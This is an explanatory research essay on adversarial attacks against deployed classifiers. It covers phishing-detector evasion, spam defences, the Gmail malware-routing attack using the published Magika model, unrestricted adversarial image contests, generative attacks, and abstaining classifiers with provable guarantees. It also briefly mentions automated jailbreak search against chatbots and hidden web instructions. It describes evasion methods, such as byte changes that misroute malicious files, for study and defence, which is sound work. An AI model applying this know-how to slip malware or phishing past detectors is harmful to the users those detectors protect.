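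Phishing provides more serious evidence because criminals make money from it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the source for the commercial detector that NIST describes. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of web pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174 of them from the 40 domains that phishers targeted most. The researchers counted the tricks on 100 pages they had picked as possible adversarial examples. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the company's name and 13 had no logo. Some pages used several tricks.

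None of this requires gradients, but Apruzzese and colleagues can't rule out that someone used them, because you can't tell from a finished page how it was made. The sample also contains only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would exclude any page an attacker had optimised until the detector confidently classified it as harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues ended a 2023 talk on the paper by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

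A larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, examined 451,000 real phishing sites and also found attackers using simple tricks such as removing the logo, which leaves a logo-based detector with no brand to check. But it lists direct attacks on the detectors' processing steps as one of three main ways of evading them, so at least some phishers seem to have thought about how the detectors work.

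### Where spammers spend their money

Attackers who use simple tricks may still have money and skill. Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, described the people attacking Facebook as well funded, with skilled full-time staff, hijacked accounts and networks of infected computers around the world.

Facebook's defences help to explain why such people wouldn't spend money on fooling a classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, describe four layers, all of which a spammer has to pass. The first looks for automated activity, and the second for fake or stolen accounts. The third looks for behaviour that differs from that of normal users, such as posting too fast. Only the last layer examines the content itself, using the kind of model that researchers usually attack.

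A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them. Facebook may also vary its response, since it can ban the account, remove the post, make the user solve a puzzle or wait. An automated search therefore doesn't get the clear feedback it needs, and the first layer tends to stop anyone who sends many requests in a short time.

Apruzzese and colleagues quote a related point about malware from Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos. He considers the expensive part of an attack to be engineering a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable trace in all of them. He considers the optimisation less expensive.

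A contest in 2021 shows how misleading it can be to measure an attacker's effort in queries. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change the code so that each page looked the same but got past seven detectors. They could submit as many pages as they liked, and each detector returned a probability that the page was phishing. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries:

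| Place | Queries | How the team worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two experts, who finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Unpublished |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The first team was the most efficient by the official measure. It may also have used the most working time, although it spent part of the 42 days watching how many queries its rivals used. A criminal who pays staff by the hour would probably prefer the fourth team's method, as long as nobody was counting queries.

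### Records of reported incidents

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a journalist describing one might use neither phrase, and a victim who never noticed an attack would not report it.

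MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, contains fuller descriptions. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, discuss four of its cases, and in three of them the people who found the weakness were researchers:

- Security researchers noticed that the email company Proofpoint was including its spam model's scores in the headers of scanned emails. They sent many emails, trained a copy of the model on the scores, and used the copy to design messages that got through.
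- A team at Kaspersky attacked its own company's malware detector, also by training a copy.
- Researchers found source code and passwords of the face recognition company Clearview AI on a badly configured server. A criminal could have used them to obtain the model.
- In China, two fraudsters turned photographs into moving faces with a deepfake app and fed them to a tax system's face check through a modified phone. Their shell company then issued fake tax invoices.

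The fraudsters are the only criminals on the list. They used an injection attack of the kind that threatens remote identity checks. Eykholt and colleagues describe it as closer to brute force than to clever optimisation.

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real attacks, mostly from the same catalogue. They objected to many because the attacker could reach the same goal more easily, would gain nothing, or was an academic with no malicious purpose. One attack was a hat with a printed sticker above the forehead that stops face recognition. The wearer hopes to go unnoticed, but such a strange sticker is likely to attract attention.

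Their list can't show how common guesswork is compared with automated search, because they left out attacks that relied only on human effort. Such attacks, including the 2016 campaign in which Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, are some of the best evidence that real attackers guess.

Automated search also leaves a trail that defenders can detect. In an experiment by Eykholt and colleagues, a black-box attack on an image classifier succeeded in all 100 trials, using about 72 queries on average, most of them nearly identical. When the researchers added a program that compared each query with the previous 50, it caught the attacker before the attack succeeded in 87 trials. An attacker could avoid detection by sending enough harmless images between queries, but this made the attack slower and more expensive. Someone who tries a few unrelated tricks by hand doesn't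 produce a series of near-identical queries.

### How much access attackers have

The case studies provide little evidence of how many systems an attacker could search the way researchers do. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, which a white-box attack requires. The figure rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required.

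About 16% of respondents said they limited outsiders to fewer than 100 queries, and about the same share said they set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000 queries, the range that 8 of the 11 published black-box attacks in the comparison needed.

These figures describe access, so they don't show that an attack would work on any of the systems. The researchers recruited volunteers, largely through social media and personal contacts, and about a fifth to a quarter of the respondents skipped some of the relevant questions. Still, the survey supports Grosse and colleagues' view that research is "often too generous with the attacker", at least about what the attacker knows and how often they can try.

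### A malware router that gradients could fool

Gmail's malware scanner was one of the exceptions. Running every scanner on every attachment would take too much computation, so Gmail first checks for known malware and then determines the file's type to choose a suitable scanner, such as one that specialises in PDFs. One of the programs that identified the type was Magika, a neural network that Google had published for anyone to download.

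Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, recognized that an attacker wouldn't have to fool the PDF scanner if Magika, the model Gmail uses to route files to scanners, sent the file to a different one. The published copy of Magika had the same parameters as Gmail's, so the researchers could calculate gradients on their own computers without sending Gmail any trial files.

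Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, from the beginning, the middle and the end. The attack uses the gradient to estimate which of these bytes affect the label most. It tries new values for them, keeps the change that helps most and repeats. When the files didn't have to keep working, changing five bytes per file was enough to make Magika mislabel 90% of them.

They then added the payload requirement that the file open in the right program and still do its harm, so the attacker could change only bytes that the program ignores, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive. The attacker now had to change 13 bytes to reach 90%, and with more changes the attack always succeeded on the seven file types they tried. The two tests used different files, but the requirement seems to have added only about eight bytes to the changes needed. This agrees with what Sheatsley and colleagues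 found for network records, and in this case the altered files were shown to work.

With Gmail's permission, Nasr and colleagues also sent a malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and it arrived. Besides using gradients, they chose a file that popular antivirus scanners didn't recognise. They also removed ".pdf" from its name because Gmail seemed to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. The recipient therefore needed an operating system that would open the file without the ending, as Ubuntu did.

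Replacing Gmail's copy with a secretly retrained one reduced the success rate of attacks that were developed on a single substitute model and changed ten bytes from 90% to 35%, but training several substitutes raised it again. The researchers developed a stronger defence, which Google now uses in Gmail. Against this defence, an attacker with plenty of resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

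Nasr and colleagues admit that malware writers don't really have to limit how many bytes they change. Nobody compares the file with an original, and most common formats have room for more than 1,000 free bytes near the beginning. A 50-byte limit is useful for comparing defences, but an attacker has no reason to keep to it.

Researchers also carried out this attack, so it is consistent with the record of what criminals do. But it contradicts the stronger claim that gradients are never worth the trouble, because hiding malware from a good scanner normally takes laborious work by an expert, and access to a published model made it easier.

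### Freedom of input and skill in searching

Critics of research on small perturbations often make two claims together. One is that real attackers can submit much more than slightly altered copies of normal inputs. The other is that they rely on guesswork and experience instead of sophisticated search. Either can be true without the other, as attacks from this section and earlier ones show:

| What the attacker may submit | Guesswork or experience | Automated search |
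|---|---|---|
| A changed version of a given item | A re-filmed boxing match | The panda labelled as a gibbon |
| Anything that carries the payload | Misspelled spam | The PDF that Magika mislabelled |
| Anything at all | A spoken command in an empty house | A fingerprint evolved to match many people |

The usual research set-up allows attackers too narrow a range of inputs to represent most criminals, and it gives them gradients or thousands of queries that criminals rarely have. Correcting only one of these mistakes can make a test worse. For example, if the tester may use only the blurring and cropping that phishers used in 2022, a detector can pass by learning to recognise blurred and cropped logos.

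The claim about inputs holds because spammers aren't given an email to modify, and this will still be true in ten years. The claim about search depends on the resources each method requires, which can change. Google changed them for attacks on Gmail when it published Magika. Automated search for jailbreaks already requires few resources against some chatbots.

Most of the evidence that attackers don't use gradients dates from 2022 to 2024. The 2026 paper on network intrusion repeats the point, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues and adds no new cases. Google and Forcepoint investigated the web more recently, and the hidden instructions they found were in ordinary language, which takes no optimisation.

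## A contest between image classifiers and free attackers

To test a classifier on images that an attacker has chosen freely, someone first has to establish what those images show. If the classifier labels a newly made picture "bicycle", that is a mistake only if the picture shows something else, and no dataset contains the correct label. A phone lock can be tested without this step because the phone either opens or stays shut.

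### Carrying a label over

If an attacker may make only small changes to a labelled image, nobody has to label the result. A photograph that a person has labelled "panda" still shows a panda if no pixel has changed noticeably, so a program can reuse that label to score thousands of altered versions. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation, and note that inputs outside this limit are difficult to evaluate automatically. They also report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose bounded changes as an easily scored toy problem, hoping that a solution would carry over to other problems.

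In their guide to evaluating defences, Carlini and colleagues argue for keeping the toy problem. They admit that it is "highly limited" and doesn't match real threats well, but it gives researchers a precisely defined quantity, computable in principle, that they can use to compare defences. A model that fails against small changes will also almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, so robustness to small changes is necessary but not sufficient.

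They also argue that a deliberate search for the worst case is useful even when no criminals are involved, because it can find failures too rare for random tests to reveal. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing this, so the system looks just like one that never fails.

Whether the bounded test is necessary depends on what the attacker controls. It is necessary against an attacker who uploads a file and can set every pixel. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can't set pixels directly, so a face matcher that fails on tiny pixel changes might still resist everything the thief can print or mould.

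Gilmer and colleagues reply that the hope behind the toy problem hasn't come true. The best solutions train the model directly on the bounded attack, and the resulting robustness doesn't seem to extend to other attacks. Even within the toy problem's rules, measurements of robustness have been unreliable. Three papers together showed that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. Goodfellow is an author of both Gilmer's paper and the guide, and the two are easy to reconcile, because a test can be necessary even if writing many more papers about it would be a poor use of effort.

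### A strong defence outside its limit

The strongest MNIST defence of 2018, which Madry and colleagues trained on bounded attacks, shows this failure to generalise. Gilmer and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% by changing the background freely. Their attack using randomly angled lines needed a median of only six queries to succeed.

These attacks avoid the labelling problem without limiting distance. The background attack doesn't change the strokes, so a 7 remains a 7 however far the image is from the original. The tester still needs a rule for which pixels matter. Brightness is enough on MNIST, but on a photograph somebody might have to outline the object by hand. Because both attacks start from a labelled digit, they are content-preserving perturbations and don't help with an image that has no original.

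### Bird or bicycle

In September 2018, a group at Google and a researcher from OpenAI proposed a contest that would drop the limit and pay people to label the images. Attackers could submit any image of a bird or a bicycle, including their own photographs, 3D renderings, composites and pictures from a generative model (Brown and Olsson, 2018, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*).

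The rules appear in Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. A defender submits a model $f$ that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Write $S_{bird}$ for the images that every human judge calls a bird, and $S_{bicycle}$ for those that every judge calls a bicycle. The attacker has to

$$\text{find } x' \in S_{bird} \text{ with } f(x') = \text{bicycle}, \quad \text{or } x' \in S_{bicycle} \text{ with } f(x') = \text{bird}$$

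One such image breaks the defence. The model may abstain on every image an attacker sends, but it must correctly classify 80% of a private set of clean pictures, so that it can't simply abstain on everything. It may abstain on the rest of that set.

Attackers would receive the source code, the training code and the trained model. The organisers insisted on this because they wanted models that make no confident mistakes, rather than models whose mistakes are hard to find. Every few weeks a review board would pick promising defences and offer a small prize for breaking each one. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half of the prize pool, whose size the organisers had not yet fixed. New defences would also have to withstand every image that earlier attackers had submitted.

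Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because people can easily tell them apart, modern classifiers can reach perfect accuracy on ordinary test pictures, and a hand-written program probably couldn't distinguish them. But near-perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't make a model safe. Gilmer and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with many dimensions in which an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model failed on fewer than one ordinary input in 100 million.

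### Judges who have to agree

At least three people would look at each submitted image. Each judge had to answer that the image definitely contained one of the two objects and definitely didn't contain the other, and be confident that no other judge would disagree. The object had to fill at least half of the picture, with no part cut off or hidden. The object also had to be real, so toys, paintings and sculptures didn't count, although a photorealistic rendering did. A defender who disagreed with the judges could appeal.

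The rules were this strict because a single wrong label could make a perfect defence lose the prize. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018), the majority vote of five paid labellers matched the known label of MNIST digits 99.6% of the time. The contest would have let each team submit ten images a day, or 900 in 90 days, and at an error rate of 0.4%, three or four of those would get the wrong label. Requiring unanimity should lower that rate, but attackers with money at stake would also look for pictures that people misjudge.

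The contest's written rules didn't settle every case. Ecosyste.ms' *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples issues and pull requests*, a list of questions about the contest's code, includes five in a row from one user about the images and their labels. The user asked, among other things, what "occluded" means, which of the supplied images are unambiguous and whether some training labels are wrong.

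The attackers in Brown and colleagues' contest are content-constrained, although Brown and colleagues call them "unconstrained", because every image has to clearly show a bird or a bicycle. A spammer has to include the advertisement to make a sale, whereas the contest has its requirement so that the judges can determine the right answer.

The judges' discarding of some images limits what a victory would have proved. They would discard television static because it has no correct label, so a model that confidently called all static a bird could still have won. They would also discard a picture of a bird riding a bicycle, or of a bicycle half hidden behind a tree, although half-hidden bicycles are common in photos taken outside a contest.

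Under the abstention rule, a defender could also win with a model that answers only when a picture closely resembles the ordinary photographs it was trained on, and abstains on everything else, including many clear pictures of birds. The organisers allowed any method of abstaining, and theorists later proved guarantees for classifiers that abstain on unfamiliar inputs. Whether such a model is useful depends on how often it receives unfamiliar pictures when nobody is attacking it.

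### A perfect score in the warm-up

The organisers wanted defences to beat three fixed attacks before the contest opened. SPSA estimates the gradient from the model's outputs and uses it to make small changes to the pixels. The boundary attack uses only the model's decisions and moves along the border between the two classes. The third attack tries many rotations and shifts of each picture by brute force.

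The project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists the best results and scores on common corruptions of the images. All figures are accuracies at 80% coverage, meaning the model abstains on 20% of the images.

| Defence | Clean images | Common corruptions | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
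| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Undefended, trained on ImageNet | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Undefended, trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |

The page also gives results for a version of MNIST with only two digits. A network trained by Madry's method scored 19.6% against SPSA and 0% against the other two attacks.

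A high score against fixed attacks can mean very little. Brown and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately useless defence, a few lines long, that adds random noise to each image and reports every answer as exactly 0 or 1. The noise keeps shifting the border that the boundary attack tries to follow, and the rounding leaves SPSA no gradient to estimate. The defence stops both attacks completely without making the classifier any better. It doesn't help against rotations and shifts, because that attack tries them all.

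Qin and Uesato's entry was a more serious attempt. It combined training on attacks with a technique from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin et al., 2019), which encourages the loss to change almost linearly near each training image. On ImageNet, the same technique achieved 47% accuracy, a record at the time, against a strong white-box attack that changed each pixel by up to 4/255. Telling birds from bicycles is easier than sorting images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but an attacker with full access to the bird-or-bicycle model and a free choice of image would probably still have had a good chance of fooling it.

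The main contest apparently never opened, so there is no record of how long any defence would have lasted. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a dated copy of the project's page, includes a status note from April 2020 in which the organisers wrote that they were verifying the perfect entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The code last changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025. Users have since asked whether the organisers had abandoned the project.

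### Pictures made to order

Song and colleagues had meanwhile found a way to produce labelled images in bulk. They trained a generator, the kind of network that made the artificial fingerprints, to draw images of a requested class. If the researchers request a 7 and the generator draws one properly, they can label the image as a 7 without inspecting it.

Write $g(z, y)$ for the picture that the generator draws of class $y$ from a list of random numbers $z$, and $t$ for the wrong label the attacker wants. The attack looks for the $z$ that minimises

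$$-\log f(t \mid g(z,y)) \; - \; \lambda \log c(y \mid g(z,y)) \; + \; \mu R(z)$$

The first term is small when the target classifier $f$ is confident in the wrong label. The second is small when $c$, a separate classifier trained with the generator, still assigns the image to the requested class. $R(z)$ penalises moving far from a random starting list. Without this penalty, the search might keep returning the same picture. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the balance between the three terms.

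Five people then labelled each picture, and the attack counted as a success if the majority saw the requested class. Song and colleagues tested three networks trained to resist bounded attacks:

| Images | Bounded attack | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Faces, sorted by sex | 20.5% | 91.1% |

They also attacked two MNIST networks with proven limits on their error rates. Changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could cause errors on at most 35.0% of images for one network and 5.8% for the other. The generated digits succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time, respectively.

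The success rates of the two kinds of attack measure different things. A bounded attack's rate is the share of given images for which it causes an error. In the test of the networks with proofs, Song and colleagues included only pictures the network had already misclassified, so their rate is the share in which people saw the intended digit. The remaining 11% to 13% failed because people did not see that digit. For the digit 1, people confirmed only 48.3% of the pictures in one test and 57.3% in the other.

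The proofs concern small changes to given images, so these results don't refute them either. Song and colleagues say so, and Carlini and colleagues state as a general rule that an attack outside a defence's stated limits may be useful research but doesn't break the defence.

An attacker could also make bigger changes to a real image. When Song and colleagues raised the limit to 0.31 per pixel, an ordinary bounded attack fooled the first of the two networks 86.0% of the time, nearly the same rate as the generator. But when people were shown an attack image next to a real one, they picked out the altered digit 92.9% of the time and the generated digit 76.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The generator therefore helps mainly when the image has to look real to a person.

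Generated images also worked to some extent on networks they weren't designed for. The most effective set, which combined generation with small pixel changes, reduced the accuracy of the better-protected of the two networks from 98.2% to 63.0%.

### A generator that adapts

In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) changed the generator instead of searching for a suitable $z$ each time. They continued training it with an extra reward for pictures that the target classifier misclassified. Their method was 400 to 2,000 times faster than the earlier one.

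The rewards for fooling the classifier and for realism conflict. When Dunn and colleagues trained a generator from scratch, the two rewards pushed it in nearly opposite directions. They got better results by starting with a generator that already produced realistic images and by training it on realism alone at some steps.

They attacked an MNIST network proven robust to small changes, and people confirmed the intended digit in 80% of the pictures that fooled it. In another test, people tried to pick the generated digit out of ten and failed about half the time. If it were indistinguishable from the others, they would be expected to fail 90% of the time.

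The two teams also define success differently. Song and colleagues count only images that look realistic, so their inputs must be non-suspicious as well as content-constrained. Dunn and colleagues also measure realism, but they accept any image whose class is recognisable, however odd it looks.

Retraining the classifier on generated pictures didn't stop the attack. In each round, Dunn and colleagues added 80,000 of these pictures to the training data and trained the classifier until it classified almost all of them correctly. They then let a fresh copy of the original generator adapt to the new classifier. After 30 rounds, a fresh copy could still learn to fool the classifier with most of its pictures. Networks retrained on fooling images had the same weakness, since the attacker could switch to a kind of image they hadn't been trained on.

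On ImageNet, the adapted generator fooled a standard classifier more than 99% of the time after only 40 training steps. But that figure is based on the class the generator was meant to draw, and nobody checked whether the pictures showed it. When Dunn and colleagues aimed for particular wrong labels, a common score for image quality typically dropped from 70 to 12. If a picture of a dog becomes unrecognisable, labelling it as something else isn't a clear mistake.

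### Diffusion models and missing judges

Most recent attacks of this kind use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until a picture appears. At each step, *ScoreAdv* (2025) calculates how to change the picture so that the target classifier is more likely to output the wrong label, then changes it slightly in that direction. The paper contrasts newer methods of this type with an early one that used an older kind of generator and produced images of limited quality.

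The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) covers several such attacks, including ScoreAdv, AdvDiff, SemDiff and NatADiff. NatADiff, which steers generation using the boundary between classes, is among the newest to pass review at a major conference. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) lists it as an ICLR 2026 paper.

The word "unrestricted" has come to be used more loosely. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing unrestricted attacks on people, includes methods that change an object's texture or the hair colour in a portrait. These methods start from a given picture, so they are content-preserving perturbations and not images made from scratch. *SCOOTER* also criticises earlier studies for not properly measuring whether people notice the attack. That criticism makes sense for an altered portrait, but an image made from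 scratch has no alteration to notice, so the judges only need to say what it shows.

Many studies don't ask people to judge the images. *SCOOTER* reports that many papers on unrestricted attacks skip any check of image quality, while others use automatic scores that predict human perception poorly. Better generators should produce the requested image more often, which makes a missing check less serious for ordinary pictures. But an attack pushes the generator towards pictures that a classifier mislabels, and some of those will be hard for people to label too.

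## A theorem about arbitrary test inputs

The bird-or-bicycle contest, proposed in 2018, would have let a defence abstain on any image an attacker sent. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved a guarantee for classifiers that may abstain. Even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier and can send any test inputs, the share of wrong answers stays below a limit that shrinks as the training data grow.

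### Two ways to fail

A selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs. It returns $h(x)$ if $x$ is in $S$ and abstains otherwise. The theorem covers questions with two possible answers, 0 and 1, and assumes that some rule $f$ gives the right answer for every input.

The learner (the training program) first fits $h$ to $n$ labelled examples from the ordinary source of inputs. Then $n$ fresh inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$ arrive from the same source. The attacker, who knows $h$, $f$ and the learner's whole method, may replace any number of them with anything at all. The learner sees the resulting test inputs $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_n$ without labels, and only then chooses $S$. Two numbers measure how well it did:

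$$\text{wrong answers} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : \tilde{x}_i \in S \text{ and } h(\tilde{x}_i) \ne f(\tilde{x}_i)\}$$

$$\text{needless abstentions} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : z_i \notin S\}$$

The two measures of failure are wrong answers on the inputs that actually arrive and needless abstentions on the inputs that would have arrived without an attack. A model can easily avoid either one alone, since always abstaining prevents wrong answers and never abstaining prevents needless abstentions. Abstentions on the attacker's own inputs don't count, because abstaining may be the only sensible response to them.

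### Why the learner must abstain, and must see the test inputs

Suppose every training example is the same picture. The examples then give no information about the right answer for any other picture, so a classifier that must always answer can only guess. An attacker would send only pictures on which the classifier guesses wrong.

Abstention doesn't help enough if the learner fixes $S$ before seeing the test inputs. If $S$ contains even one input that $h$ gets wrong, the attacker can find it and send it $n$ times. Each copy looks ordinary by itself, so the learner can detect the attack only by looking at the test inputs together.

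Goldwasser and colleagues tried this attack on handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters, found one misclassified image of each letter, and made 3,000 copies of each image, slightly changing one pixel in each copy. The copies made up half of the test set. SelectiveNet, a leading selective classifier that chooses where to abstain without using the test inputs, had an error rate of 76.8%. When capital letters replaced the copies, its error rate was 0.8%.

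A simplified version of their own method trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and abstained on any input that clearly came from the test set. It made few errors and few needless abstentions in both experiments. However, the attack was easy to spot because it used 24,000 near-copies of eight pictures.

### The algorithm

The full algorithm, Rejectron, needs a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a class $C$ of candidate rules that is fixed in advance and contains the correct rule $f$.

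1. Choose from $C$ the rule $h$ that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. It makes none, since $f$ is in $C$ and makes none.
2. Search $C$ for a rule $c$ that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, abstain wherever $c$ and $h$ disagree, and go back to step 2.
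4. Otherwise stop, and answer with $h$ everywhere else.

Because $c$ and $h$ fit the training data equally well, the data can't show which is right where they differ. Abstaining on every such disagreement could leave the algorithm with very few inputs to answer, so it abstains only when $c$ and $h$ disagree on many test inputs.

For step 2, Goldwasser and colleagues give each candidate a score:

$$s(c) = \frac{\#\{\text{remaining test inputs where } c \ne h\}}{n} - (n+1)\,\frac{\#\{\text{training inputs where } c \ne h\}}{n}$$

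The first term is at most 1, and a single disagreement on the training data carries a penalty of slightly more than 1, so the winner has no such disagreements. The optimiser that fitted $h$ can also find this winner if it is given an artificial dataset in which each training input appears $n+1$ times, labelled with $h$'s answer, and each remaining test input appears once, labelled with the opposite answer. Every completed round removes more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

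### An interval on the line

Let the inputs be numbers, and let $C$ contain a rule for every interval, including the empty one. Each rule outputs 1 inside its interval and 0 outside. The correct interval, which isn't given to the learner, runs from 3.5 to 6.5. The ten training points are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, so 4, 5 and 6 are labelled 1 and the rest are labelled 0. Suppose the optimiser returns the rule for the interval from 4 to 6 as $h$.

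The attacker knows that $h$ is wrong just outside its ends. Of the ten test inputs, they leave 1.4, 2.3, 4.7, 5.2, 8.5 and 9.1 alone and replace the other four with 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 and 6.4. A classifier without abstention would get 40% of the test set wrong.

With $\epsilon = 0.15$, the algorithm finds in the first round that the interval from 3.6 to 6.4 agrees with $h$ on all the training points and disagrees on four of the ten test inputs. It therefore abstains on inputs from 3.6 up to 4 and from just above 6 up to 6.4. In the second round, no interval that fits the training data disagrees with $h$ on any remaining test input, so the algorithm stops. It has abstained on all four attack inputs and made no mistakes. It would still be wrong about 3.55, which was not one of the test inputs.

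More rounds are necessary if the training data contain no positive examples. Suppose the correct interval runs from 6.2 to 6.8, so all ten training points have the label 0 and $h$ always answers 0. The positive interval could then lie in any gap between neighbouring training points. The test inputs are 1.3, 2.4, 2.6, 4.5, 6.3, 6.4, 6.5, 6.6, 7.8 and 9.2. In the first round, the algorithm abstains from 6.3 to 6.6, which covers four inputs. In the second, it abstains from 2.4 to 2.6, which covers two. It then stops, because no gap holds more than one remaining input, which is 10% of the test set and within the tolerance. The abstention from 2.4 to 2.6 was unnecessary because $h$ is correct there, but the training data don't rule out a positive interval in that gap.

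### The bound

The guarantee depends on how flexible the class $C$ is. A class shatters a set of points if, for every possible way of labelling them, some rule in the class produces those labels. Its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, $d$, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Intervals can shatter two points, because an interval can cover both, either one alone, or neither. They can't shatter three, because no interval covers the outer two and misses the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2.

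Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, wrong answers and needless abstentions are each at most

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

whatever test inputs the attacker chooses, provided that the algorithm uses $\epsilon^*$ as its tolerance. For intervals, with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test inputs and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is 7.6%. With a million of each it is 0.9%. A class with a VC dimension of 100 would have a limit of 6.5% even with a million.

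The limit on wrong answers follows from the stopping rule. The correct rule $f$ is a candidate for $c$ because it belongs to the class and agrees with $h$ on the training data. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the remaining test inputs, $f$ would disagree with $h$ on every input $h$ got wrong, and the algorithm would have continued.

A probability argument limits needless abstentions. The training examples and the fresh inputs come from the same source, so we can treat them as $2n$ inputs drawn together and split at random into two equal piles. The algorithm never abstains on a training example, so it can abstain on a region containing $k$ of these inputs only if all $k$ are fresh. For any particular region, the chance of that is at most $2^{-k}$. After $T$ rounds, the algorithm can have produced at most $(2n)^{d(T+1)}$ different regions on these inputs. For large enough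 $k$, the product of these two bounds is still tiny, so the attacker has almost no chance of making the algorithm abstain on a region that contains many ordinary inputs but no training examples.

This protection takes a lot of data. The error falls roughly as $d/n$ without an attacker but as $\sqrt{d/n}$ here, so cutting it tenfold takes about a hundred times as much data instead of about ten. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can do better, and that reaching a given error takes a correspondingly large number of test inputs as well as training examples.

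The bound also limits only the share of wrong answers. In the example with 10,000 test inputs, about 760 could still be wrong. To rule out every error, $\epsilon$ would have to be below $1/n$, and the theorem's limit on needless abstentions would then exceed 100%. The guarantee is useful against a spammer who has to get thousands of pictures through, but not against an attacker who needs one success, as in the contest, where one wrongly labelled bird would have broken a defence.

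### What the theorem assumes

The correct rule has to belong to the class. A larger class is more likely to contain it but has a higher VC dimension, so the learner needs more data. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on up to 1% of both training and test examples, then for some classes no algorithm can guarantee a total of errors and needless abstentions below about 3.5%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a much weaker guarantee for Rejectron, which even with unlimited data allows up to about 30% errors and 57% needless abstentions.

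The correct rule also has to stay the same between training and testing. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of explicit images, whose legality in the US they say depends only on the image. Many rules for chatbots don't meet this condition, because the right response can depend on the date or on who is asking.

The test inputs have to be available as a batch. An image site could check each day's uploads overnight and remove pictures afterwards, but a phone can't collect thousands of unlock attempts before deciding on the first one.

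Finally, the algorithm needs an optimiser that always finds the best rule in the class. Finding that rule is NP-hard even for very simple classes, as Klivans, Patel and colleagues note in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026). An approximate search may overlook $f$ and every other rule that disagrees with $h$ on many test inputs, in which case the algorithm stops too early and leaves the errors in place.

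### Weaker optimisers and tests of a whole batch

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, weakened the requirement on the optimiser. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, splits the inputs by $h$'s output. Within each part, it looks for rules that select test inputs but hardly any training inputs, and abstains on the inputs they select. This requires only a "reliable" learner, which has to avoid just one of the two kinds of mistake. They also proved that no weaker learner is enough, because any algorithm that meets the guarantee can be used as a reliable learner.

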